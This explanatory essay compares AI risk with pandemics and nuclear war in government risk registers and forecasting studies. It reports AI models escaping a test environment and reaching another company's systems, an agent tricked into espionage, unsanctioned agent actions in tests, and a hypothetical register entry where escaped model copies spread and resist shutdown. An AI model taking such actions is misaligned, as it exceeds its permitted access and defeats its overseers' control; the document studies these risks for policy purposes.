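# How governments weigh the risk from advanced AI against other national security concerns

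## What it means for a government to make AI risk a priority

The idea that governments should treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a danger on the level of pandemics and nuclear war reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside" other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

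The first two signatories are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both hold the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors at Chinese universities, scholars of pandemics and nuclear technology, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. Meta's leaders had not signed. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed.

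The word "alongside" puts AI in a group with pandemics and nuclear war but doesn't rank them. The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, and it doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction. It also groups outcomes of different severity. Extinction is the extreme case of an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic harm to humanity's prospects. A pandemic or a nuclear war could be a global catastrophe, an event that kills a large share of humanity, and still fall far short of extinction. This difference does no harm in a one-line appeal, but it matters a great deal to anyone who has to compare the risks numerically.

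In a short preamble, the organisers said they wanted to make it easier for experts to voice worries about severe risks, and to show how many shared them. Two people behind the statement made stronger claims elsewhere. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called in the press release for as much effort on AI as the world had put into nuclear risk. David Krueger, the machine learning professor who initiated the statement, has since told Canadian parliamentarians that AI should be every nation's "number one foreign policy priority".

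On the day the statement was released, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They took "global priority" to mean the most important and most urgent problems, and denied that extinction from AI was one of them. They thought that most signatories themselves expected runaway AI to be some way off. That point was fair in 2023 but is weaker now. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* tells governments to prepare for the possibility of superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, within five years. Their other objection, which has held up better, was that a malicious or reckless person using AI could probably do any harm that a rogue AI might do, and do it sooner. A government that promises to act on "AI risk" therefore has to say which risk it means.

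### Four dangers under one name

The most familiar danger is misuse, in which criminals or hostile states use AI as a tool. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group, which it identified as Chinese, had tricked its coding agent into running an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. It adds that such campaigns have so far relied on old weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A government worried about misuse will patch its own networks and press AI companies to find out who their customers are.

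Loss of control is a different problem, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and can no longer be reliably corrected or stopped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment whose advisory panel included nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that existing systems could not yet cause it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, had broken out of a test environment it believed to be isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

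That episode doesn't meet the full definition, and Woodward and Rogoyski object even to calling the models "rogue". They blame the people who lowered the safeguards and failed to seal the environment. On either account, the fix is up to the developer, through better containment, better testing and tighter limits on what a model can access. Screening customers would not have helped, because the developer was running the models itself.

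A third worry is that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US Senate, gave the example of an AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyber defences that it would allow a "splendid first cyber strike". The natural response is to develop AI faster, and Mitre urged the US government to look for such capabilities itself. But he also listed the race as a security problem, because companies and states hurrying to be first could set off the conflict they hope to deter. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises Mitre's argument, including his warning that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse.

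The last danger is dependence on foreign suppliers. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and Woodward and Rogoyski say they had no contractual remedy. A government that fears a repeat will want AI sovereignty, meaning the ability to use and govern AI without being open to coercion by foreign suppliers or governments. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses the term more simply, for how far a nation controls its own AI technology, and *Sovereign AI* (2025) treats it as a matter of degree. Most states can achieve only partial sovereignty, because the United States and China control about ninety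 per cent of the computing power behind the leading systems.

The June order also shows how these aims conflict. Washington apparently acted out of concern about cyber misuse, but its allies, whose dependence had been only a theoretical risk, suffered an actual loss.

A state can pay for open-weight AI models so that it doesn't depend on another government for access. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, so no foreign government can switch it off. But attackers can use it too, nobody can recall it, and Bengio and colleagues note that its safeguards are easier to remove. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The strongest closed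 models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, succeeded six or seven times in ten.

Some measures serve several aims at once. In a newsletter a week after its statement, the Center for AI Safety pointed to legal liability for developers, which would cover harms from copyright infringement to chemical weapons. Testing models also serves several aims. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) observe in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that the ability to copy itself to new machines, or to persuade people, makes a model more dangerous both when a criminal uses it and when no one controls it. Such measures are a reasonable first step for an official who wants to avoid a fight with colleagues.

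### Why officials who agree that AI matters still disagree

Agreeing on what it means to prioritize AI risk does not settle policy, because officials also differ about what AI will become. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts the public statements of researchers and executives into three camps, which it calls dominance, extinction and replacement. Two of its four authors list addresses at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and the paper ends by calling for early international limits. The three categories are useful even to readers who reject that conclusion.

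For a government, making AI risk a priority mostly means judging whether AI will become powerful enough to overturn the present order of states and economies and, if it does, whether its makers will be able to control it.

People in the replacement camp answer no to the first question. They expect AI to take over many human tasks and to speed up science and growth. Some foresee mass unemployment, or public life overwhelmed by convincing fakes. But they think states will continue to exist and no country will use AI to subdue all the others.

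The dominance camp answers yes to both questions. It argues that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, a better system produces the next improvement sooner, so a small lead widens without further human effort. In this view, the leader then turns its advantage into weapons and cyber operations that rivals cannot counter. The argument depends on the leader keeping control of its AI systems.

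The extinction camp accepts almost everything in that story except the last assumption. Its members believe the methods for controlling a superintelligence will not be ready in time, so whoever finishes first, the result will be human extinction or, in milder versions of the view, permanent subjugation.

Suppose three officials, one from each camp, are advising on a large national computing centre for AI. The official who believes in replacement would judge it as industrial policy and ask about jobs and electricity. The official who believes in dominance would ask whether it keeps the country, or the ally it relies on, ahead of the adversary. The third would ask whether it intensifies the race, and might support it only for safety research or as leverage in talks on a halt. Each could sincerely call AI the government's top priority. More evidence about present harms would not settle their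 disagreement, which is about a forecast. Amadori and colleagues fear that the uncertainty may be resolved only when it is too late to negotiate.

People don't always fit into a single camp, as the paper acknowledges. Amodei belongs to all three. He signed the extinction statement, has argued that companies in democracies must have better models than China's, and has written an essay in which AI transforms medicine without upending the political order. These positions are compatible, since someone unsure of the forecast may reasonably hedge, but an official should ask which doctrine a piece of advice rests on and not rely on the adviser's reputation. The taxonomy also offers little on dependence, the danger that many governments have already encountered.

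### What a priority uses up

A government can agree with the 2023 statement without changing what it does. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, reposted it and replied in one sentence that the government was "looking very carefully at this". A government makes a danger a priority when it takes resources away from work on other dangers, and four resources in particular are scarce.

Making AI risk a priority takes money, and how much depends heavily on which danger a government has in mind. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite growth of two to three and a half times a year in the cost of leading-edge systems. Full independence is therefore expensive, while most rich states can afford a testing institute or a basic cyber security programme. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators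 on tight budgets not to dismiss loss of control, but also not to strip funds from risks with firmer evidence. They grade the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which rates the quality of studies on systems available up to mid-2025, not how likely the risk is. Their advice is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, responsible researchers cannot test the most dangerous capabilities under realistic conditions, so the evidence for this risk may always look thinner than the evidence for others.

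Leaders' time is even scarcer. When a ministry of industry wants open models and a security agency wants them restricted, someone senior to both, such as a prime minister, has to decide. Britain spent some of its leaders' time on AI risk in November 2023, when it hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The leaders there asked for the assessment that Bengio chairs.

Making AI risk a priority also uses diplomatic capital, the goodwill and leverage a state draws on when it asks others for something. Woodward and Rogoyski want states without leading AI companies to negotiate guaranteed access to American models. Krueger wants them to press for an international slowdown or pause, which would require ways for each party to verify that the others are complying. Both requests go to Washington, and a smaller ally that makes them at about the same time will probably have to decide which one it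 is willing to give up.

The fourth is intelligence attention, meaning the analysts, technical staff and collection effort that a state assigns to a subject. Mitre told the senators that governments are not developing this technology themselves, so they have to work to learn where it stands. Time that an analyst spends counting a rival's data centres is time not spent studying how a domestic company contains its models. Britain gained some knowledge of its own by setting up an AI Security Institute, which in July 2026 published an account of nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten of its test runs.

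Published policy is a poor guide to whether a state has committed any of this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the primary texts of laws, guidance and strategies, counting the European Union as one jurisdiction. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions addressed at least three of four measures: duties to assess severe risks, testing of models, prohibitions, and the reporting of serious incidents. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were binding law, and almost none of the bodies that test models had the power to act on what they found.

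### Middle powers

All four resources are scarcer for middle powers, such as Canada, Norway, Japan and the UK, which have real diplomatic and economic influence but cannot set the terms of world politics alone. International relations scholars have never agreed on a definition of a middle power. They variously use military strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies and how a state describes itself.

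Schwab and colleagues use a narrower term, "AI middle-power", for a jurisdiction that hosts no developer of frontier models but still has some influence over how companies deploy them, through its market, regional standing or rules. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Because that standard changes over time, they use a fixed threshold from a 2025 Californian law, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Canada and France are borderline cases because the Canadian company Cohere and the French company Mistral AI both train general-purpose models, but their estimated computing power falls below the threshold. The distinction matters because a state with a frontier developer on its soil can regulate a model while the company is building it, while other states mostly encounter the model after its capabilities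 are set.

An official in such a state who wants to act on the claim first has to describe the danger precisely enough for a national risk register, the government's published list of serious risks. The official then has to estimate the danger's likelihood and rank it by expected loss, which is probability multiplied by harm. The next step is to consider the case for putting AI first and the evidence of how other governments rank it in practice. Finally, the official has to choose a strategy, for which Canada's record is the main example, find partner states, and give the priority an owner, a budget and triggers for action so that it lasts.

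## Describing AI risk so that it can stand on a national risk register

Before emergency planners can prepare for an AI disaster, someone has to describe one in a way that can be compared with floods, pandemics and power cuts. Britain is a useful example because its government publishes its risk scores and much of the method behind them. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It is meant for the businesses, voluntary groups and emergency planners who would have to cope if one of the listed risks occurred.

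### How a danger gets its score

Each risk on the register has an owner, usually a government department. The owner starts by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The scenario is not a forecast. Using the same standard for every risk keeps comparisons between them fair, since otherwise one department might describe a mild outbreak while another described an extreme storm.

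The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents, diseases and natural hazards. For malicious risks such as terrorism and cyber attack, it is two years because, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), malicious threats can change much more quickly. A department can estimate the chance of a flood from records and models, but for an attack, analysts weigh the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability, and turn the result into a percentage.

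Impact covers harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The owner scores each kind of harm from 0 to 5, and the scores combine into one overall level. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives some of the thresholds. The table shows them beside the likelihood bands, but each risk gets separate scores for impact and likelihood.

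| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Both scales are logarithmic. A risk in one likelihood band is about five times as likely as a risk in the band below, and the death thresholds also rise about fivefold at each step.

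Panels of outside technical and scientific experts then review the assessment of each risk. Every panel has an independent chair, according to a progress report on resilience from the UK Government (2026). The experts can dispute a score or point out how uncertain it is, and the register shows that uncertainty as lines extending from the risk's position on the chart.

Under this process, a pandemic has a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent, assuming that up to half the population falls ill. "Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" is one step lower on both scales in the 2026 chart, with a significant impact and a likelihood of 1 to 5 per cent. The Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, from the 2023 edition, defines this risk as a state misreading another's intentions and responding with a nuclear strike. The 2025 edition gave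 it the same impact but a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent.

A nuclear war has a lower impact score than a pandemic, probably because the scoring focuses on harm within the UK, even when the event happens elsewhere, and the nuclear war entry leaves out any war that involves Britain or its allies. So an official who wants to show that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war can't use this entry as the benchmark.

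The public chart is also incomplete. The government leaves out some highly sensitive subjects and merges others into groups, plotting each group at its members' average score. A risk missing from the published register may still be in the classified one.

### Where AI appears

AI first entered the register in 2023. According to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023), the text mentioned harmful misinformation and a possible loss of economic competitiveness. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers didn't know what to do about it. Jones, by then a minister, presented the 2026 edition to Parliament. He described AI as a new way for criminals to carry out cyber attacks and as a large opportunity for the economy.

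In the 2026 edition of the register, the government divides risks into acute ones, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, and chronic ones, which do damage over years. It counts AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and scores only acute risks. AI still affects the scores indirectly, because the owner of each acute risk has to show how chronic risks make it worse. For cyber attacks, the guide says that AI automates the work, speeds it up and lets less skilled attackers take part.

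This works well enough for misuse. In November 2026, Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had warned Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. The warning includes an attacker, a target and the same two-year period the register uses for malicious risks, so a planner could fit it into the existing cyber entries without inventing any details.

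The UK Government covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. Its 26 entries are unscored and draw on evidence reviews, workshops on possible futures and a mapping of how risks affect each other. The AI entry concentrates on frontier models and covers biased outputs, poisoned training data, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. It also links AI to cyber attacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and raises the possibility of an arms race between states. It warns that AI may advance faster than safety measures but doesn't name loss of control, and every acute event it links to AI is an attack by people.

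In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next national risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, pointed to the Chronic Risks Analysis and said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register, which includes such scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He gave no scores and made no promise about the national register.

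The government's guide to the July edition lists no entry for loss of control, either among the new risks or among those it ranks as most significant. Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water and police systems; a "digital resilience failure" modelled on the global IT outage of July 2024; and interference in democracy. The guide also mentions new entries for disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas network.

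So somebody in the British government has already written the scenarios, but outsiders have no score that they can compare with those for other risks. In April 2026, four MPs (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026) asked the government to give Parliament and the public its analysis for managing chronic technology risks, including AI. The UK Health Security Agency has set a precedent for a specialist body publishing its own list. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025) applies techniques from the national assessment to health threats over five years. The science department could do the same for AI and withhold details that would help an attacker.

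Ministers have meanwhile begun to describe the danger as something that could happen suddenly. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that in October 2026 the government pledged to prepare better for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the pledge came with no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the AI Security Institute believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI which improves itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". By preparing for AI incidents, the government is already treating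 part of the problem as acute, however its register classifies it.

### Why the government separates chronic risks, and what the split hides

The government has given three reasons for separating chronic risks from acute ones. It wants the register to be easy for people who handle emergencies to use. It says chronic risks mostly need policy changes, whereas acute risks may need an emergency response. It also argues that estimates of probability and impact work less well for problems that span a whole system and last for years.

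These are good reasons for classifying most of the risks in the AI entry as chronic. It makes little sense to estimate the chance that biased hiring software will occur by 2031, and ambulance services don't need a plan for it. The reasons are much weaker for a sudden loss of control, which would start on a particular day and require someone to decide within hours which computers to switch off. The British system still classifies it as chronic, along with every other AI risk, because some AI risks are. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and maps the steps from hazard to harm for each.

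The government once had a way to score slow-moving, or chronic, risks as well. An earlier internal guide to the classified assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, told departments to describe a chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a stated period. A department could have scored "a doubling of fraud within two years" and plotted it like any other risk. Chronic risks last appeared in the public register in 2020.

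AI is classed as a chronic risk, so it doesn't appear on the chart. A minister can see that a pandemic ranks above a large flood, but not whether either ranks above losing control of AI. Readers could easily mistake AI's absence for a low score, particularly if they don't know that the second document exists.

Giving AI a place on the chart would solve only part of the problem, because the top impact level has no upper limit. An accident that kills 1,100 people and an event that kills everyone in the country both score 5. If the scale continued, with each level still covering five times as many deaths as the one before, level 6 would begin just above 5,000 deaths, and the death of everyone in the UK, about 69 million people, would fall in level 11. The register therefore combines seven levels of harm into one. This hardly matters for stocking a warehouse or training ambulance crews, since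 no local plan covers level 11, but it matters for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the score doesn't show whether the country would survive.

The register is meant to be a sample of dangers, not a complete ranking, chosen so that planners can prepare for consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power. The earlier internal guide shows how strictly this purpose limits new entries. A department had to propose the risk with its evidence, and a cross-government group then asked whether the consequences were unique, whether the scenario was much likelier than others with similar consequences, and where it would go on the chart. The risk generally had to have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year, or there had to be credible evidence of attackers with the means and the intent. The group could set a risk aside because a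 more likely risk had a similar impact, or because there was "not enough evidence" to assess it.

Either ground for exclusion could apply to loss of control. If a department describes it as a very bad computer failure, it duplicates an existing entry. If the department describes something much worse, the evidence is thin, and may stay thin for the reasons given earlier about unsafe experiments. But the government has already accepted more uncertainty in the 2026 edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the government puts the likelihood of the new digital outage entry at 1 per cent to over 25 per cent, and its impact at moderate to catastrophic. Each range covers three of the five bands on its scale. Having published an entry that vague, the government can hardly justify leaving out loss of control merely because the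 estimate would be uncertain.

Canada would present a different obstacle. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* describes assessment sessions where federal departments, provinces, municipalities, Indigenous organisations, academics, companies and voluntary groups present evidence about disasters. The first public edition, in 2023, focused on earthquakes, wildland fires and floods. Wide participation helps with those hazards, since a mayor who has evacuated a town knows things that a ministry doesn't. It helps less with a disaster that hasn't happened yet, and few participants will have dealt with an AI developer. In Britain one department can write the scenario and defend it before a panel. A Canadian official would probably do better to bring a finished scenario to the session than to ask participants whether AI belongs on the list.

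### A sample entry for loss of control

The entry below is an illustration, not a forecast, and no government has adopted it. The trigger resembles the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. The events after the trigger are invented, including the crucial step in which the developer can no longer stop what it started.

| Part of the entry | Illustrative content | Score |
|---|---|---|
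| Trigger | An overseas developer is testing thousands of copies of an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. Some break out of the test environment and copy the model to outside servers, against the developer's instructions. | |
| Course | In the first three days, the copies use stolen passwords to take over computing capacity at cloud companies, including two that host British public services. The developer shuts down its own systems, but the outside copies keep running and return from infected backups. The cloud companies disconnect whole data centres to contain them. | |
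| Duration | Three weeks of severe disruption and six months of rebuilding. Nobody can confirm that every copy has gone. | |
| Human welfare | 120 deaths and 350 other casualties, mostly from delayed emergency care | 3 |
| Essential services | Hospitals, payments and transport work only in part for three weeks | 4 |
| Economy | £6 billion in lost output and repairs | 4 |
| Public behaviour | A rush to withdraw cash, and anger at the government and the developer | 3 |
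| Security | Police and border systems fail for several days | 4 |
| International order | A dispute with the developer's home government over who may order a shutdown | 3 |
| Environment | Negligible | 0 |
| Overall impact | Significant | 4 |
| Likelihood | Chance of at least one such event in five years | Left open |

The scores for human welfare and the economy follow the published thresholds. The other five scores and the overall level are guesses, because the government doesn't publish all of its scales or exactly how it combines them.

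The timings are similar to those in the register's own cyber scenarios. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new entry on water infrastructure lists a recovery time of several months. The entry on data infrastructure lists days or weeks to get systems running again and possibly years to restore the information.

This scenario differs from the digital outage already on the register mainly in the response it requires. Unlike an ordinary outage, it could spread to new computers while engineers are making repairs, and the government may have no way to deter or bargain with the model as it might with a human attacker. The government would need a contact at the developer who can explain the model's behaviour, legal power to make cloud companies disconnect customers, clean offline backups, and a way to recognise running copies of the model. If existing plans already provide all four, the entry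 adds little and a reviewer would be right to reject it. If any are missing, that gap is a better argument for including the scenario than the death toll.

### The choices that would change the score

Several seemingly minor drafting decisions in that table would move the entry on the chart or remove it altogether. One is how quickly the events unfold. If people hand decisions to AI systems over ten years until nobody can take them back, the emergency has no clear start date, and the government's reasons for using the chronic method apply in full. An official who cares about both versions needs an acute entry for the sudden one and a much more explicit passage in the Chronic Risks Analysis for the gradual one.

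The sample also treats loss of control as an accident, which is assessed over five years. Another official might call it a threat, because the system behaves like an intruder, and would then assess it over two years using the test of intent, capability and vulnerability. Intent is hard to assess in software, and the shorter period lowers the score. If the yearly risk stays constant, an event with a 4 per cent chance over two years has a nearly 10 per cent chance over five (1 − 0.96<sup>2.5</sup>), which moves it from the third likelihood band to the fourth with no new evidence. If models grow more capable each year, the yearly risk will probably rise, and the two-year figure will miss more of it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert survey whose probability estimates include several in the fourth band or above, also looks five years ahead.

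The score also depends on which harms count. The register counts deaths "directly attributable to the incident", and a strict reviewer might exclude patients who died because an ambulance came late. That could lower the human welfare score to 1 or 2. The scoring also concentrates on domestic harm, so an event that ruined several other countries but left most British systems intact would score lower than the sample, even though the world would be far worse off.

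A loss of control would probably set off several of the register's existing risks together, such as a data centre failure, a banking failure and a power cut. The older method scored only single events, though it asked departments to note linked risks, which share a cause or cause one another, and compound risks, which make each other worse. In March 2026 Jarvis said in Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2026) that the government encourages policy makers to identify both kinds at every update. The register's 2026 edition includes eight linked scenarios alongside its 87 standalone risks. Adding loss of control as a linked scenario would show the combined damage, while separate entries would split it into parts that each look manageable.

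The rule about excluding extremes has the largest effect. The people who signed the 2023 extinction statement were worried about the extreme case, and the instruction to leave out "highly unlikely" versions could remove it, leaving only a temporary disruption to the cloud industry. Whether it does depends on how unlikely the extreme case is. The older guide's minimum was 1 in 100,000 a year, so a severe version above that would meet the likelihood test even if it were far less probable than the one in the table.

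An official can include both, because the register already gives one risk several scenarios when their impacts differ greatly. National and regional failures of the electricity grid, for example, have separate entries in different cells. Loss of control could have one entry for an escape that people contain within weeks, scored as above, and another for an escape that they never contain, with the highest impact score and its own likelihood. Reviewers could then accept the milder entry even if they disagreed about the severe one.

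## Estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is, beside pandemics and nuclear war

The sample register entry for loss of control left its likelihood open. An official who tries to fill that gap, or to compare a far worse AI disaster with a pandemic or a nuclear war, will find plenty of published percentages, but these are based on very different things. A pandemic estimate can start from centuries of epidemics and a nuclear estimate from the use of nuclear weapons in one war and some close calls, while an AI estimate has to start from an argument.

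### Records, close calls and chains of reasoning

Many of the numbers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran in 2022. For natural disease, the forecasters could start from the historical record. Bridget Williams and the institute report in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that teams usually estimated the rate of pandemics that kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years at 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year, most often 0.3 to 0.35 per cent. At a constant 0.3 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such pandemic by 2100 would be about 21 per cent (1 − 0.997<sup>78</sup>).

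Even here the forecasters had to use judgement, and the teams disagreed about how many centuries to count and how far to trust old death tolls. They noted that air travel spreads disease faster, while vaccines and antibiotics save people who would once have died. Most forecasters put the risk below the historical rate. There is almost no record for engineered pathogens. The forecasters knew of one state in the twentieth century that had killed more than 1,000 people with biological weapons, Japan in its war against China, and of no terrorist group that had done so.

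For nuclear war, the forecasters disagreed about what to count. According to the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, most said that a nuclear catastrophe had never happened, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity, the tournament's threshold. Others counted hostile uses of any size, which gives one or two events in 77 years, or roughly 1.3 to 2.6 per cent a year. Some used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut by which the yearly chance of an event that has not occurred in *n* years is probably below 3/*n*. After 77 years that ceiling is 3.9 per cent, which is compatible with anything from almost no risk to near-certain catastrophe by 2100.

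Some forecasters estimated the risk of nuclear war from close calls, such as the Cuban missile crisis, by multiplying the number of close calls by the chance that each would have led to war. If there were ten, and each had a 1 per cent chance of escalating, the yearly risk is about 0.13 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it is about 1.3 per cent. Nobody can measure the chance of escalation, and some close calls may still be secret. The forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. Without severe cooling, even a large war might not kill a tenth of humanity.

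AI has no comparable record. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that too few people have died because of AI to establish a trend. Even a clear trend would describe today's systems, while the worry is about later ones.

One alternative is to break the catastrophe into steps and estimate each. Rose Hadshar, in an account of the tournament's AI forecasts written with the institute, sets out a well-known example by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It concerns AI systems that can plan and act strategically, and it runs to 2070:

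1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build (65 per cent).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80 per cent).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways turn out to be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of the systems in use then seek power in ways that do great harm, on the order of a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).

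Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all four is their product, about 14 per cent. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe lower, at 5 per cent. The method's weakness is that small differences between estimates multiply. A reader who puts the third step at 10 per cent gets about 3 per cent for the whole chain, and one who puts every step at 90 per cent gets 66 per cent. Breaking the problem into steps helps two people who disagree find out which step they disagree about, though it adds no data.

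### The tournament of 2022

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or extinction risks in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests on short-term events, mostly in politics and economics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

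Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored higher if they were right. This method rewards effort, but also agreement with the group.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of living people within five years, and extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000. Today, a catastrophe would mean over 800 million deaths. The table gives each group's median forecast for a catastrophe.

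| Cause | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |

The organisers kept engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because a debate about how to cause a pandemic might have spread dangerous ideas. Instead, they asked about these pathogens in a separate survey, without discussion. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of an engineered-pathogen catastrophe by 2100 was 0.8 per cent.

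The order changes for extinction. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing it by 2100, nuclear weapons 0.074 per cent and engineered pathogens 0.01 per cent. Specialists in each field gave 3 per cent, 0.55 per cent and about 1 per cent respectively. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. These views are consistent, because a nuclear war would probably hit the northern hemisphere hardest and spare some remote islands, while an AI trying to kill everyone might keep searching for survivors. The tournament therefore gives no single answer to whether AI belongs "alongside" nuclear war, as the 2023 statement put it, and officials making the comparison have to specify how bad an outcome they mean.

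The gap between superforecasters and experts is harder to interpret. It was much wider for AI than for nuclear war, and months of argument with money at stake changed few minds. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower risks. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth at this, the median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3 per cent, against 12 per cent for all AI experts. Their lower estimates might be a sign of better judgement, but Hadshar notes that superforecasters beat experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members talk to each other a lot.

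The groups of experts were also small and unrepresentative of their fields. Only 30 AI experts and 13 nuclear experts answered the question about catastrophe, and seven biology experts completed the final survey on pathogens. One commenter under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, quoting the full report, writes that about 42 per cent of experts and 9 per cent of superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken extinction risks seriously. Another notes that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

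The same discussion shows that estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on the format of the answer. In a parallel survey of the public, people who gave their answer as odds, such as one in a million, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect practised forecasters less, which is likely, but nobody had tested it on them.

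### What the forecasters got wrong

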